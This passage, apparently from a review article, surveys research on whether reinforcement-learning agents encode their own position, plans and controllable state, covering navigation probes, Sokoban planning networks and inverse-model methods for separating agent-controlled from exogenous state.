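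In their last main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues decoded the agent's past positions from its current memory. They trained a separate decoder for each number of steps back, up to 256. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoder received a memory from a different trip, so the memory keeps some record of the path.

The decoders did worse on positions along a detour. Wijmans and colleagues interpret this as selective forgetting, in which the agent keeps what is relevant to reaching its goal and drops the rest. They suggest that this partly explains why the second agent takes shortcuts.

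The decoding result is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. Decoding error may be higher because the memory stores detours in a form that is harder to read. The measure may also inflate the error, since it divides by the distance between the past and present positions, which tends to be shorter when a path loops back. An agent could also take shortcuts without forgetting, because if it remembered a side room as a dead end, it would have good reason to walk past it. To test whether the second agent has forgotten the side room or remembers it as a dead end, experimenters could block the direct route and see whether the agent tries the room again.

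### Where the evidence stops

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation for both animals and machines, but this claim goes beyond their experiments, whose limitations they list. The agents moved on flat floors in houses, where the regular layout makes unseen space easier to guess, and the result might not hold for a drone in a forest. Their movements had no random error. Every agent used an LSTM, and its memory lasted for a single episode, whereas an animal or a working robot spends much longer in the same surroundings.

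"Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents" distinguishes its "map" from the cognitive map that the neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel described. An animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is starting. The blind agents almost always had that information. Their memories are therefore good evidence of a learned spatial record but only slight evidence of self-location.

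Wijmans and colleagues also do not explain how the LSTM adds a wall to its record, which of the 3,072 numbers hold the layout, or how the policy uses them to choose a direction. Experimenters could begin to answer these questions by editing the memory so that the decoded floor plan shows a wall across an open doorway. An agent that relies on that record should then look for another way round.

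## Which tasks lead an agent to represent where it is

The blind agents stored the layout of a house while the simulator gave them their coordinates. Agents in other studies have cameras, lack coordinates, or train on an objective that includes their own position. Comparing the agents helps identify when an agent learns to represent where it is.

### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues also studied an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to visible surfaces. They could not repeat the memory transplant, because this agent's routes were already so short that a second agent had little room to improve on them. They did try to decode floor plans from its memory. Floor plans decoded from the trained network's memory overlapped slightly less with the true map than those decoded from an untrained network's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but had higher class-balanced accuracy,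 which averages the accuracy on free cells and on blocked cells (61.8% against 53.1%).

Wijmans and colleagues do not consider this convincing evidence either way. They conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can see a table and steer around it without remembering where it is. It may still remember something less detailed, such as which rooms connect, and rely on the camera for the rest. The comparison with the blind agents is also imprecise because the sighted agent trained on a different set of houses.

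Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, tested sighted agents for self-location more directly. Some agents had to find a type of object, such as a bowl, in a simulated room. Others had to reach a point, with a sensor reporting its distance and direction at every step. The researchers used non-linear probes to read several quantities from the recurrent state, including the agent's distance and direction from its starting place. They moved trained and untrained networks along the same paths, which had been recorded from a person exploring the rooms and sometimes bumping into things on purpose.

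In the better object-finding agent, training made it easier to decode the target's distance and visibility, whether the space ahead was free, and whether the agent had already visited its current location. It did not make the agent's distance or direction from the start easier to decode. This makes sense, since an agent can recognise a place from its appearance and approach an object it sees without measuring how far it has come. But this agent found its target in only 46% of episodes, and a more successful one might track its position better.

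The best point-reaching agent succeeded in 92.5% of episodes. A probe could decode the agent's distance from the start, but only while the target sensor worked. The probe relied mostly on units whose activity hardly changed during an episode, and partly on units that also encoded the distance to the target. Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the probe combined information from both.

A removal test on a point-reaching agent shows how easily such a result can mislead. The experimenters fixed the 50 units most useful for decoding distance from the start at their average activity, and success fell almost to zero. But six of these units were also among the 50 most useful for decoding distance to the target, and removing those six alone caused a drastic drop. The agent clearly needed its distance to the target, but the test doesn't separately show that it needed its distance from the start.

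### A large world seen through a small window

The ForageWorld agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues have more reason to keep track of their position, because they see little of the arena at a time and do better if they can return to food and water they found earlier. Agents without a recurrent network performed much worse, so the task rewards memory.

Linear probes on the recurrent state decoded the agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The experimenters fitted the probes on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes could not reliably decode egocentric position.

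These results come from the agents whose training included a loss that penalised errors in predicting their own position. Without this loss, position could be decoded only at chance level. The loss therefore built in the position code, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' memory and planning as emergent. The loss also specified allocentric coordinates, so the failure to decode egocentric ones is weak evidence that the task itself favours an allocentric frame.

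An agent can move only a limited distance in 50 steps, so an accurate record of its current position already narrows down where it was and where it will be. Decoding those past and future positions therefore does not require the agent to have a separate memory or plan for each moment.

Agents trained without the extra loss performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to agents being unable to encode their position when they learn from reward alone. This is plausible because a lost agent in a large arena can wander for a long time before seeing anything useful. But the loss may also have improved the agent's memory in other ways, and the experimenters did not edit the position code to test whether the agent would change course. Agents without the loss moved much like those with it, so they may have used landmarks or a position code that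 a linear probe cannot read.

Even with those reservations, the result suggests that a task can benefit from self-location even when training on reward alone doesn't produce it. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related difficulty in robots. Conventional mapping software explicitly combines successive views into one map, while a network trained to choose actions from sensor readings has to learn how to combine them, and doing so efficiently remains a challenge.

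### How the task and the actions shape the code

An agent can also represent its position without memory if a single view is enough to determine it. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained memoryless networks with a 240-degree field of view in a square room whose walls had different colours. In the guidance task, the agent had to reach an unmarked place that never moved, while in the aiming task it had to reach a red cylinder that moved every ten trials.

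The experimenters also varied the available actions. Allocentric actions moved the agent in one of six fixed compass directions, whichever way it faced. Egocentric actions moved it forward or turned it 60 degrees to the left or right. When agents had both sets, they came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming. When they had only one set, they could still learn either task, but their networks developed different codes:

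| | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (fixed, unmarked goal) | Place-like units | No place-like units |
| Aiming (visible, moving goal) | Few place-like units, and far fewer units tuned to the goal's egocentric offset than with egocentric actions | Mostly units tuned to the goal's egocentric offset |

One way to explain these results is by what the best action depends on. If the goal never moves and the agent can step in any compass direction, the best step from position p is the same for every heading θ, so units that respond to p and ignore θ provide what the agent needs. If the agent can only turn or go forward, the best action depends on both p and θ. In aiming with egocentric actions, the best action depends only on the cylinder's egocentric offset, which the agent can see without working out p.

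Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also added noise to the units. In guidance with allocentric actions, disrupting place-like units reduced success more than disrupting other types did. In aiming, noise in a single unit of any type ruined performance. These results are evidence that the guidance agent uses its place-like units, but a stronger test would change those units' activity to the pattern for another location and check whether the agent sets off in the direction that would be right from there.

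Place-like units also accompanied better generalization. When agents learned the guidance task from 80% of the possible starting places, those with egocentric actions did worse than the other agents from the remaining 20%, and the gap grew in larger arenas. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that the agents with egocentric actions had memorized responses to particular views.

Designers can instead build both frames into an agent. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* describes an agent that separately learns which states tend to follow one another in egocentric and in allocentric coordinates. Adding the value estimates from the two frames helped the agent adapt when the barriers and reward moved. This is evidence that both frames are useful, but it doesn't show that a network would develop both by itself.

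### Place-like units in a maze

In a maze, different places can look alike, so an agent may have to combine views over time. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent to find an invisible goal in a fixed maze from first-person images. The agent, which learned a policy together with an estimate of future reward, reduced each image to 16 features, about 2.5% of which were active on average. Each active feature started a pulse that moved along a fixed chain of units, one unit per step, so activity farther along the chain meant the agent had seen the feature longer ago.

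The agent was not trained to report its position, but many of its units became active only in particular parts of the maze. The experimenters scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units whose activity revealed the most about location, in the first layer after the memory. The average trip grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while the success rate fell by only 4.9%. Scrambling the connections of the 32 least informative units did no harm. The agent evidently depends on the informative units, but these may also be more active overall, so a comparison with equally active units would be fairer.

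The architecture contributed to this result, because Lin and colleagues designed the input to be sparse, which encourages units to respond in only a few places. An agent with an LSTM and richer visual input reached the goal more often (93% against 86%), but its units did not have such localized fields. Lin and colleagues suggest that this agent behaved more as if it were searching visually, because its input revealed more about the goal.

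That interpretation fits the conjecture that relying on good sensors is easier than mapping. But the two agents differed in both input and memory, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. The LSTM may also encode position without localized fields. During training, its output became more similar for nearby locations, although the similarity depended on direction. Applying a position probe to both agents would be more informative than searching for units that resemble place cells.

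### Reaching a goal by responding to views

An agent can reach a fixed, hidden goal without remembering where it has been. Govoni and Romanczuk (2025), in *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, used simulated evolution to train memoryless networks in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. The agents sensed which wall lay in each of several directions, but not how far away it was.

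The networks developed two strategies. Some agents walked straight until two neighbouring corners appeared at particular angles, then turned sharply towards the next stretch of their route. Others looped and spun while drifting towards the goal. When the experimenters added information about distance, agents took nearly direct paths.

These networks have no memory between steps, so they cannot perform path integration. Govoni and Romanczuk therefore make a good case that responding directly to views is enough for a task that researchers often assume requires a map. But they did not test whether the networks encode position, and Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's networks, which also lacked memory, developed place-like units. Govoni and Romanczuk's experiment gives reason not to infer a map from successful navigation, but it does not show that their networks fail to encode position.

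### The same architecture in a grid and a tree

The most informative comparison of tasks uses a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate each item in a sequence to earlier ones. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan gave it a record of exploration in a new environment, followed by the agent's current state, and trained it to predict the best action. They used supervised learning on correct actions, not reinforcement learning, but never trained the network to output the agent's position.

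In one set of environments, each cell of a 5-by-5 grid had a random code. The codes changed between environments, so the network had to infer each cell's position from the recorded moves and the relations between codes. A linear probe on the second of the network's three layers could already decode the current cell's coordinates in new environments with a combined error of less than one cell, compared with an average of 2.4 for always guessing the centre. The direction to the goal was also decodable, and the agent often took shortcuts through cells missing from the record.

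Blocking the second layer's attention to remembered moves near the current cell or the goal made the network's choices worse. This is consistent with the network comparing the two positions to find a direction, although the experimenters did not edit the coordinates directly.

Fang and Rajan trained the same architecture on tree-shaped mazes. Coordinates are less useful there, because a straight line between two branches is not a route. In all but 6 of the test maze's 127 states, the best action is to move back towards the root. The network's activity captured only the coarse structure of the maze. The network seemed to mark the remembered moves on the path between the root and the goal, and otherwise to move back towards the root.

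### What the comparison supports

The table covers the main agents. Memory demand means how much the agent gains by keeping information that its current input does not supply.

| Agents | Sensing | Memory demand | Trained to report position? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, blind | Own coordinates and heading | High | No | Memory contains a usable record of the house |
| Wijmans and colleagues, sighted | Depth camera, own coordinates and heading | Lower | No | Mixed evidence of a map |
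| Dwivedi and colleagues, finding objects | Camera | Moderate | No | Training adds nothing to decoding of position relative to the start |
| Dwivedi and colleagues, reaching points | Camera, distance and direction of target | Low | No | Distance from start decodable, perhaps through target information |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, extra loss | Small window | High | Yes | Allocentric position decodable, egocentric position not |
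| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, no extra loss | Small window | High | No | Position at chance, worse performance in large arenas |
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | Wide view of room | None | No | Code depends on task and actions |
| Lin and colleagues, sparse input | First-person view | High | No | Place-like units |
| Govoni and Romanczuk | Directions of walls, sometimes distances | None | No | Goal reached, no position probe |
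| Fang and Rajan, grid | Random cell codes, record of exploration | High | No | Coordinates and direction to goal decodable |

Agents tend to encode the spatial information that determines their next action. When the best action depends on a location in a fixed frame, an agent may learn to encode its own position. When it can simply approach a target that it sees or that a sensor reports, it tends to encode the target's position relative to itself. This explains the contrast between guidance and aiming, the transformer's different codes in grids and trees, and the weak evidence of self-location in Dwivedi and colleagues' agents.

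ForageWorld is the clearest exception. Its agents had a narrow view, needed memory and performed better in large arenas when they trained on position, but their position was not decodable when they trained on reward alone. An agent may therefore fail to learn its location even when knowing it would help. The LSTM in Lin and colleagues' maze is a less certain exception, because it lacked localized fields but may have encoded position in another way.

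The evidence is weaker that better sensors make an agent less likely to represent its location. The agents with richer sensing also differ in training environment, architecture or task. A direct test would train the same network in the same houses with cameras of different ranges, then compare how well a probe decodes position from each trained network and from its untrained control.

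## How agents represent their own future moves and effects

An agent that encodes where it is may also encode where it is about to go and what it will change on the way. MuZero, for example, does this by design. It learns a model of its environment and searches through possible futures before each move. Model-free agents have no built-in model or search, and the best evidence that they can still represent their own future moves comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

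### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a grid of floor and walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a network for such problems, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), without building in a planning procedure. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on those in the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same rule everywhere, and a pooled summary carries information across the whole board. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times (three "ticks") before each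 move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a DRC on 900,000 levels with an 8-by-8 grid, and it solved 97.3% of new levels. Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers per square. The designers built in this grid layout, but training determined what the network stores in it.

### Decoding a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never. They got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

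Most squares are never used again, so a probe could be accurate just by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used an F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms, and averaged it over the five classes. They compared probes on the agent's memory with probes on the board itself:

| What the probe receives | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
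|---|---|---|
| Memory at that square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Board at that square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory in the 3-by-3 block around it | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Board in the 3-by-3 block around it | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Adding the neighbouring squares helps the board probes much more than the memory probes, which suggests that the network stores each predicted move at the square where it will happen. The baseline is the board rather than an untrained network, but Bush and colleagues also found that the scores rose during training, mostly early on.

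The agent's memory seems to work more like a map with an arrow on each square of the route than like a timed list such as "left, left, up". The order of the moves is implicit, because each arrow leads to the next square. To test for a timed list, the researchers trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes but beat their board baseline by only a small margin.

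A decodable map is still a less reliable guide to behaviour than the explicit plan of an agent with a built-in planner. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) found in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such plans were much more informative about future actions than the neural activity of other agents.

### The plan improves with extra computation

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded map became a better prediction of the agent's later behaviour. Nothing on the board changed, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

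Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target earns an immediate reward but seals off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long. In the examples they show, the decoded route extended backward from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

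In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Their probe for box moves predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. The decoded plan also improved faster during loops than at other times, so the agent apparently learned to delay until its plan was ready.

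### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues changed it. If g is the list of numbers at a square and w is the probe's direction for an answer such as "right", they replaced g with

g + w

which makes the probe more likely to decode "right" there. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the memory to make the agent take the long one.

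A simplified board shows how this works. Suppose an open 5-by-5 board has a box in column 2, row 2, counting rows from the bottom, and a target in column 2, row 4. The short route is two pushes up. The experimenters add "right" at the box's square and "never" at the square above it, and a successful intervention changes the decoded box plan as follows:

| Square | Decoded before | Edit | Decoded after |
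|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2, row 2 (the box) | Up | Add "right" | Right |
| Column 2, row 3 | Up | Add "never" | Never |
| Column 3, row 2 | Never | None | Up |
| Column 3, row 3 | Never | None | Up |
| Column 3, row 4 | Never | None | Left |

The first two rows show only that the edit worked on the probe. The other three are more informative because the experimenters didn't edit those squares, and the network filled in the rest of the detour. However, an agent that replans from the new board after the box has moved to the right might show the same three arrows. Bush and colleagues' examples show the plan after four steps, by which time the agent has had a chance to move.

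They ran two versions of the experiment on 200 levels each, one redirecting the agent's walk and the other a box. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
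| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions were similar in size to the probe directions, so general disturbance doesn't explain most of the effect. It may explain some, since random edits sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of the walking levels, though this rate varied widely between edits.

### Do the probes detect a plan or features of the board?

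The agent's future moves depend on the visible board, so the probes might only be detecting features from which a route could be computed, such as a clear line of floor between a box and a target. The agent might have no plan until it acts. The comparison with the raw board can't rule this out, because a linear probe on a few squares is too simple to work out a route.

The interventions show that the agent uses the decoded features. They also make it unlikely that the features only describe the board, since adding the feature for "right" makes the agent push the box right. But an edit might still work by changing how the network represents the board. Adding "never" to a square might have the same effect as putting a wall there, which any competent agent would go round. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for the agent's walking routes than for box routes.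 The strong results for walking routes may therefore depend partly on the agent treating the edited squares as obstacles.

Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. In 200 levels with a corridor like the one above, the agent solved none without extra time. The experimenters then edited only the agent's representation of the entrance square, adding the direction of its future step into the corridor. When they made this edit at the second layer, the agent often pushed the first box out of the way and solved the level. Editing a later move changed an earlier one, as we'd expect if the agent adjusts its moves to fit a plan.

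The most direct evidence of how a DRC represents future moves comes from its weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 of a DRC's channels and identified 59 "path channels" that hold future moves. A channel is one of the numbers that the network stores at every square. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box at that square will go right. Clearing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%.

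The connections between path channels extend a route one square at a time. Activity for "right" at one square produces the same activity at the next square to the right, where a push would take the box. The weights therefore contain part of a model of what actions do, although nobody trained the network to predict the next board. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls add negative values, which can spread back along a route and erase it.

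On one board, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but then the down-first route suppressed the other within a few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Connections that extend routes and choose between them are strong evidence that the network computes a plan internally, because a list of board features would not need them. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connections in four more independently trained networks.

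Researchers disagree about how much this resembles search, in which a planner generates several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that runs from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The 2025 analysis partly reconciles the two views. Routes compete, but a shorter route tends to win because it connects box and target sooner, and the network does not seem to count the steps in a route.

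It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this architecture and game, which are unusually well suited to each other. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network that had no recurrent memory and refined its plan from layer to layer. In a version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence of the original map of the agent's steps, but their probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They did not report interventions in that game.

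### A plan for one's own body and a forecast of the scene

A plan and a forecast can have the same content, such as "this box will go right", but they affect behaviour differently. If an experimenter edits an agent's forecast of a rolling ball's path, the agent may dodge in the wrong direction, but the ball's path doesn't change, so the edited forecast turns out false. An edited plan tends to come true because the agent carries it out. By this test, the Sokoban agent has a plan, since it usually took the route that the edit specified.

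Every change on a Sokoban board results from the agent's actions, so a complete forecast of the board would include the agent's plan. The experiments therefore do not show that the network distinguishes its own moves from other events. Pac-Man would allow a better test because its ghosts move by themselves, but Bush and colleagues probed only for the agent's moves. Experimenters could also decode the ghosts' future squares from the network, then edit its representations of both paths. If the network distinguishes the two, the agent should follow its own edited path, while editing a ghost's path should change only how the agent responds to that ghost.

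The evidence is also stronger for the agent's plan for the boxes than for its plan for its own body. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) edited both plans at ordinary moments in difficult levels. Edits to the box plan changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time, compared with only 7.1% for edits to the agent's own path. When they counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, the rates were 82.5% and 20.7%.

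Editing the path channels directly, as in the 2025 study, brought the success rate to 86.3% for box moves and 53.2% for the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the remaining gap by noting that the channels for the agent's moves matter only when it is not pushing a box, but their test included moments when it was. This may also explain Bush and colleagues' high success with walking routes, since their levels made the agent choose a path before it reached any boxes.

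Bush and colleagues found that the network still formed routes from boxes to targets when there was no agent on the board, though in some levels these routes later disappeared. The box plan does take account of where the agent can go, since on ordinary boards the network dropped routes that would have required the agent to stand somewhere it could not reach.

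## Separating what the agent controls from the rest of the world

Most environments, unlike a Sokoban board, contain things that move by themselves. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the agent controls a chicken, while the cars move regardless of what the agent does. Researchers have developed several methods that learn to separate what the agent controls from what moves by itself. Most of them find what the agent can affect, which overlaps with the agent's body but is not identical to it.

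### Why a world model need not mark the agent

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* writes the transition rule as P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t), where the action a_t is a separate variable but the agent's body and position are part of the state s_t. A network can correctly predict that the chicken will move up when the action is "up" without marking the chicken as the thing the agent controls.

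The model still contains this information indirectly. If someone runs the model twice from the same state, once with "up" and once with "down", only the chicken's predicted position will differ. But the agent's policy cannot use this difference unless designers supply it or training leads the network to compute it.

### Regions of the screen that respond to the controls

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, turned this comparison into a definition. Contingency awareness, a term from research on infants, is the recognition that some of what one will observe next depends on one's own choice of action. Let o^a(x, y) be the colour of a pixel in the next frame if the agent takes action a after the history h. The contingent region is then

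C(h) = {(x, y) : o^a(x, y) ≠ o^a′(x, y) for some actions a and a′}

The software that runs the games can return to a saved moment, so Bellemare and colleagues tried different actions from the same point and recorded which pixels differed. They trained a classifier on these records to predict, from the colours around a pixel, whether it belongs to the contingent region. They then estimated the position of the player's character, assuming that it moves smoothly. They combined this estimate, which was one of 100 screen positions, with the inputs of a simple learning agent. The agent could then learn, for instance, that a car on the left matters only when the chicken is near it.

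They tested the method on 46 games they had not used to design it. Adding the position raised the agent's score significantly in 17 games and lowered it in 7. With a different set of basic inputs, it raised the score in 22 games and lowered it in 6. Another version, which replaced the saved moments with a learned model of pixel changes, improved scores with the second set of inputs but made no significant difference with the first.

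The tracker could also follow the wrong thing. In the game Asterix, the agent's actions affected the icons showing its remaining lives, which made tracking less accurate. In first-person and side-scrolling games, the agent's movement changes much of the screen, so the contingent region gives little information about where the agent is.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the agent's location with an inverse model, which infers an action from the observations before and after it. Their network takes two consecutive frames and divides the screen into a 9-by-9 grid. For each square, it computes a list of action scores e(i, j) and a weight α(i, j). The weights add up to 1, and the predicted action probabilities are

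softmax(Σ α(i, j) e(i, j))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training penalizes wrong predictions of the action, so the weight tends to settle on squares that reveal it. In Freeway, the chicken's movement reveals the action and the cars' movements do not. The square with the largest weight serves as an estimate of the agent's location, although nobody supplied locations during training.

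In the four games where Choi and colleagues measured the error, the estimate was typically one or two squares from the true location, which is rough on a grid nine squares wide. They used it to encourage exploration. The agent earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the same combination of location, room and score so far. The table gives the best average scores during training:

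| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13 | 574 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar images | 412 | 276 | 31 | 0.0 |
| Bonus with learned location | 6,635 | 5,316 | 204 | 34.0 |
| Bonus with true location from the game's memory | 6,600 | 24,296 | 1,100 | 34.0 |

The rough estimate was as good as the true location in Montezuma's Revenge and Freeway, but much worse in the other two games. The bonus also depends on the room and the score, so the gain over the first two rows does not come from location alone. The location estimate affects what the policy learns, but the policy receives only the game's frames as input, so these scores do not show that it represents the agent's location.

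Both methods look only one step ahead. While the agent is mid-jump in Montezuma's Revenge, its actions have no effect, so consecutive frames cannot show which action it chose. *Mega-Reward* (2019) argues that such methods find only what the agent controls directly, and tries to include indirect effects.

### Predicting an action from a later observation

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, extended the inverse model to several steps. In their method, AC-State, an encoder f turns each observation x into one of a limited number of codes. A classifier receives the codes of two observations k steps apart, together with k, and predicts the first action taken between them. The loss is

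−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_(t+k)), k)

which is low when the classifier assigns a high probability to the action that the agent took. Training draws k at random from 1 to a maximum K. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the method looks for one that uses the fewest codes.

The theory assumes that the environment's state has two parts. The controllable state s responds to actions, and the exogenous state e changes by itself:

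P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(e′ | e)

Lamb and colleagues divide the world into the part the agent controls, s, and everything else, e, and assume that neither affects the other. They argue that, given enough data, the encoder with the fewest codes recovers s and discards e. Their proof requires that the number of controllable states is finite, that actions change them deterministically, and that the agent can reach each one from every other. The agent must also explore widely while collecting data and choose its actions without regard to e.

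Suppose an agent moves at random on a 5-by-5 grid, where walking into a wall leaves it in place. A flickering screen next to the grid has eight lamps, each on or off, which gives 2^8 = 256 patterns. Every observation shows both the agent and the screen, so there are 25 × 256 = 6,400 possible observations.

Suppose the agent starts in the centre, at column 3, row 3, and two steps later is at column 2, row 2, counting rows from the bottom. It must have gone left and then down, or down and then left, so its first action was "left" or "down" with equal probability. The lamps do not change these odds. The encoder can therefore give the same code to all 256 observations of the agent in that cell without increasing the loss, and the preference for fewer codes leads it to do so.

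Merging two cells would increase the loss. If the agent had ended at column 4, row 4, its first action would have been "right" or "up". With one code for both cells, the classifier would have to choose among four equally likely actions instead of two. The encoder therefore keeps a separate code for each cell, which reduces 6,400 observations to 25 states. With four actions, a planner has to learn the results of 100 state-action pairs instead of 25,600.

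A one-step inverse model could give those two cells the same code without losing accuracy, because they have no neighbouring cell in common. Whenever the agent enters or leaves one of them in a single move, the other cell in the move is enough to identify which one it was. The two cells need different codes only at k = 2.

### What the inverse models found

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and passing people. From 14,000 images, AC-State learned codes that matched the nine positions perfectly. When a separate network reconstructed the images from the codes, the arm appeared in the right place and the television screen was blank. A one-step inverse model merged three of the positions, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them, merged positions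 that looked alike.

In a second test, each observation showed nine mazes with a separate agent in each, and the recorded actions controlled only one of the agents. After 3,000 steps, AC-State had almost perfectly identified the controlled agent's position and ignored the other eight. All nine agents worked the same way, so the encoder could identify the controlled one only by its response to the actions. This resembles the screen of identical figures that De Freitas and colleagues used. But the actions controlled the same agent throughout, so the encoder could learn to rely on a single fixed maze. The result does not show that it would detect a change in which agent was controlled.

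The third test used images from inside a simulated house, with a camera that moved up or down at random. AC-State kept the agent's position in the house and discarded the camera's height, which the agent did not control. An engineer would probably count the camera as part of the agent's body, but a definition based on control leaves out any part that moves by itself.

In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) used the same objective without limiting the encoder to a small number of codes. They trained the encoder on recorded behaviour, then trained a policy on its output. The recordings included changing background videos and a view of nine agents, only one of which responded to the actions. These policies outperformed those trained with the other representations in the comparison.

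Without the limit, the inverse objective does not reward the encoder for keeping irrelevant information, but it does not force the encoder to discard it either. Lamb and colleagues point out that an encoder that copies the whole observation also achieves the lowest loss. The good results of Islam and colleagues' policies are therefore weaker evidence of a clean separation than the match between AC-State's codes and the arm's nine positions.

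### Modelling both parts, or starting from the body

Factored world models also learn the part of the world the agent can't control. Denoised MDPs, a 2022 method by Wang and colleagues, also takes observations and actions as input. The model learns to generate the observations from a state with separate controllable and uncontrollable parts, and an agent can then plan with the controllable part alone. Lamb and colleagues, who review the method, accept that it can find the correct controllable state but object that the model must first learn everything it will later ignore. In the grid example, it would have to learn how 256 lamp patterns follow one another, which could take as many as 256 × 256 = 65,536 probabilities.

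That extra work is useful when the reward depends on something the agent cannot control. For example, a pedestrian cannot change a traffic light that runs on a timer. If crossing on red brings a fine but the light does not physically stop anyone, AC-State would treat the light as exogenous and discard it, while a factored model would keep it in its second part. AC-State's codes are enough for choosing the best actions only if the reward does not depend on the exogenous state.

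Robot engineers can avoid some of this inference because they know what their robot looks like. Gmelin and colleagues (2023), and Hu and colleagues in work on robot-aware control, give the learning system the robot's outline or its kinematics, the geometry that links joint angles to the position of each part. A program can calculate which pixels the robot covers from its kinematics, a detailed model of its shape, and the camera's position, and then train a separate model for everything else. This separates the robot's body from the world, rather than what the robot controls from what it doesn't, so a block in its gripper counts as part of the world. The self-representation is built in, so it becomes wrong if a part bends and nobody updates the description.

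### When the controllable state is not the agent

Islam and colleagues tested agents that can move an object. In one grid world the agent pushed a block, and in another it pulled the block. The learned representation captured the positions of both the agent and the block. On a 5-by-5 grid, an agent and a block that cannot share a cell have 25 × 24 = 600 joint positions, so the controllable state would grow from 25 values to as many as 600. This is correct if the goal is to represent everything the agent can affect, but the result is not a representation of the agent's body, because nothing in the state marks where the agent ends and the block begins.

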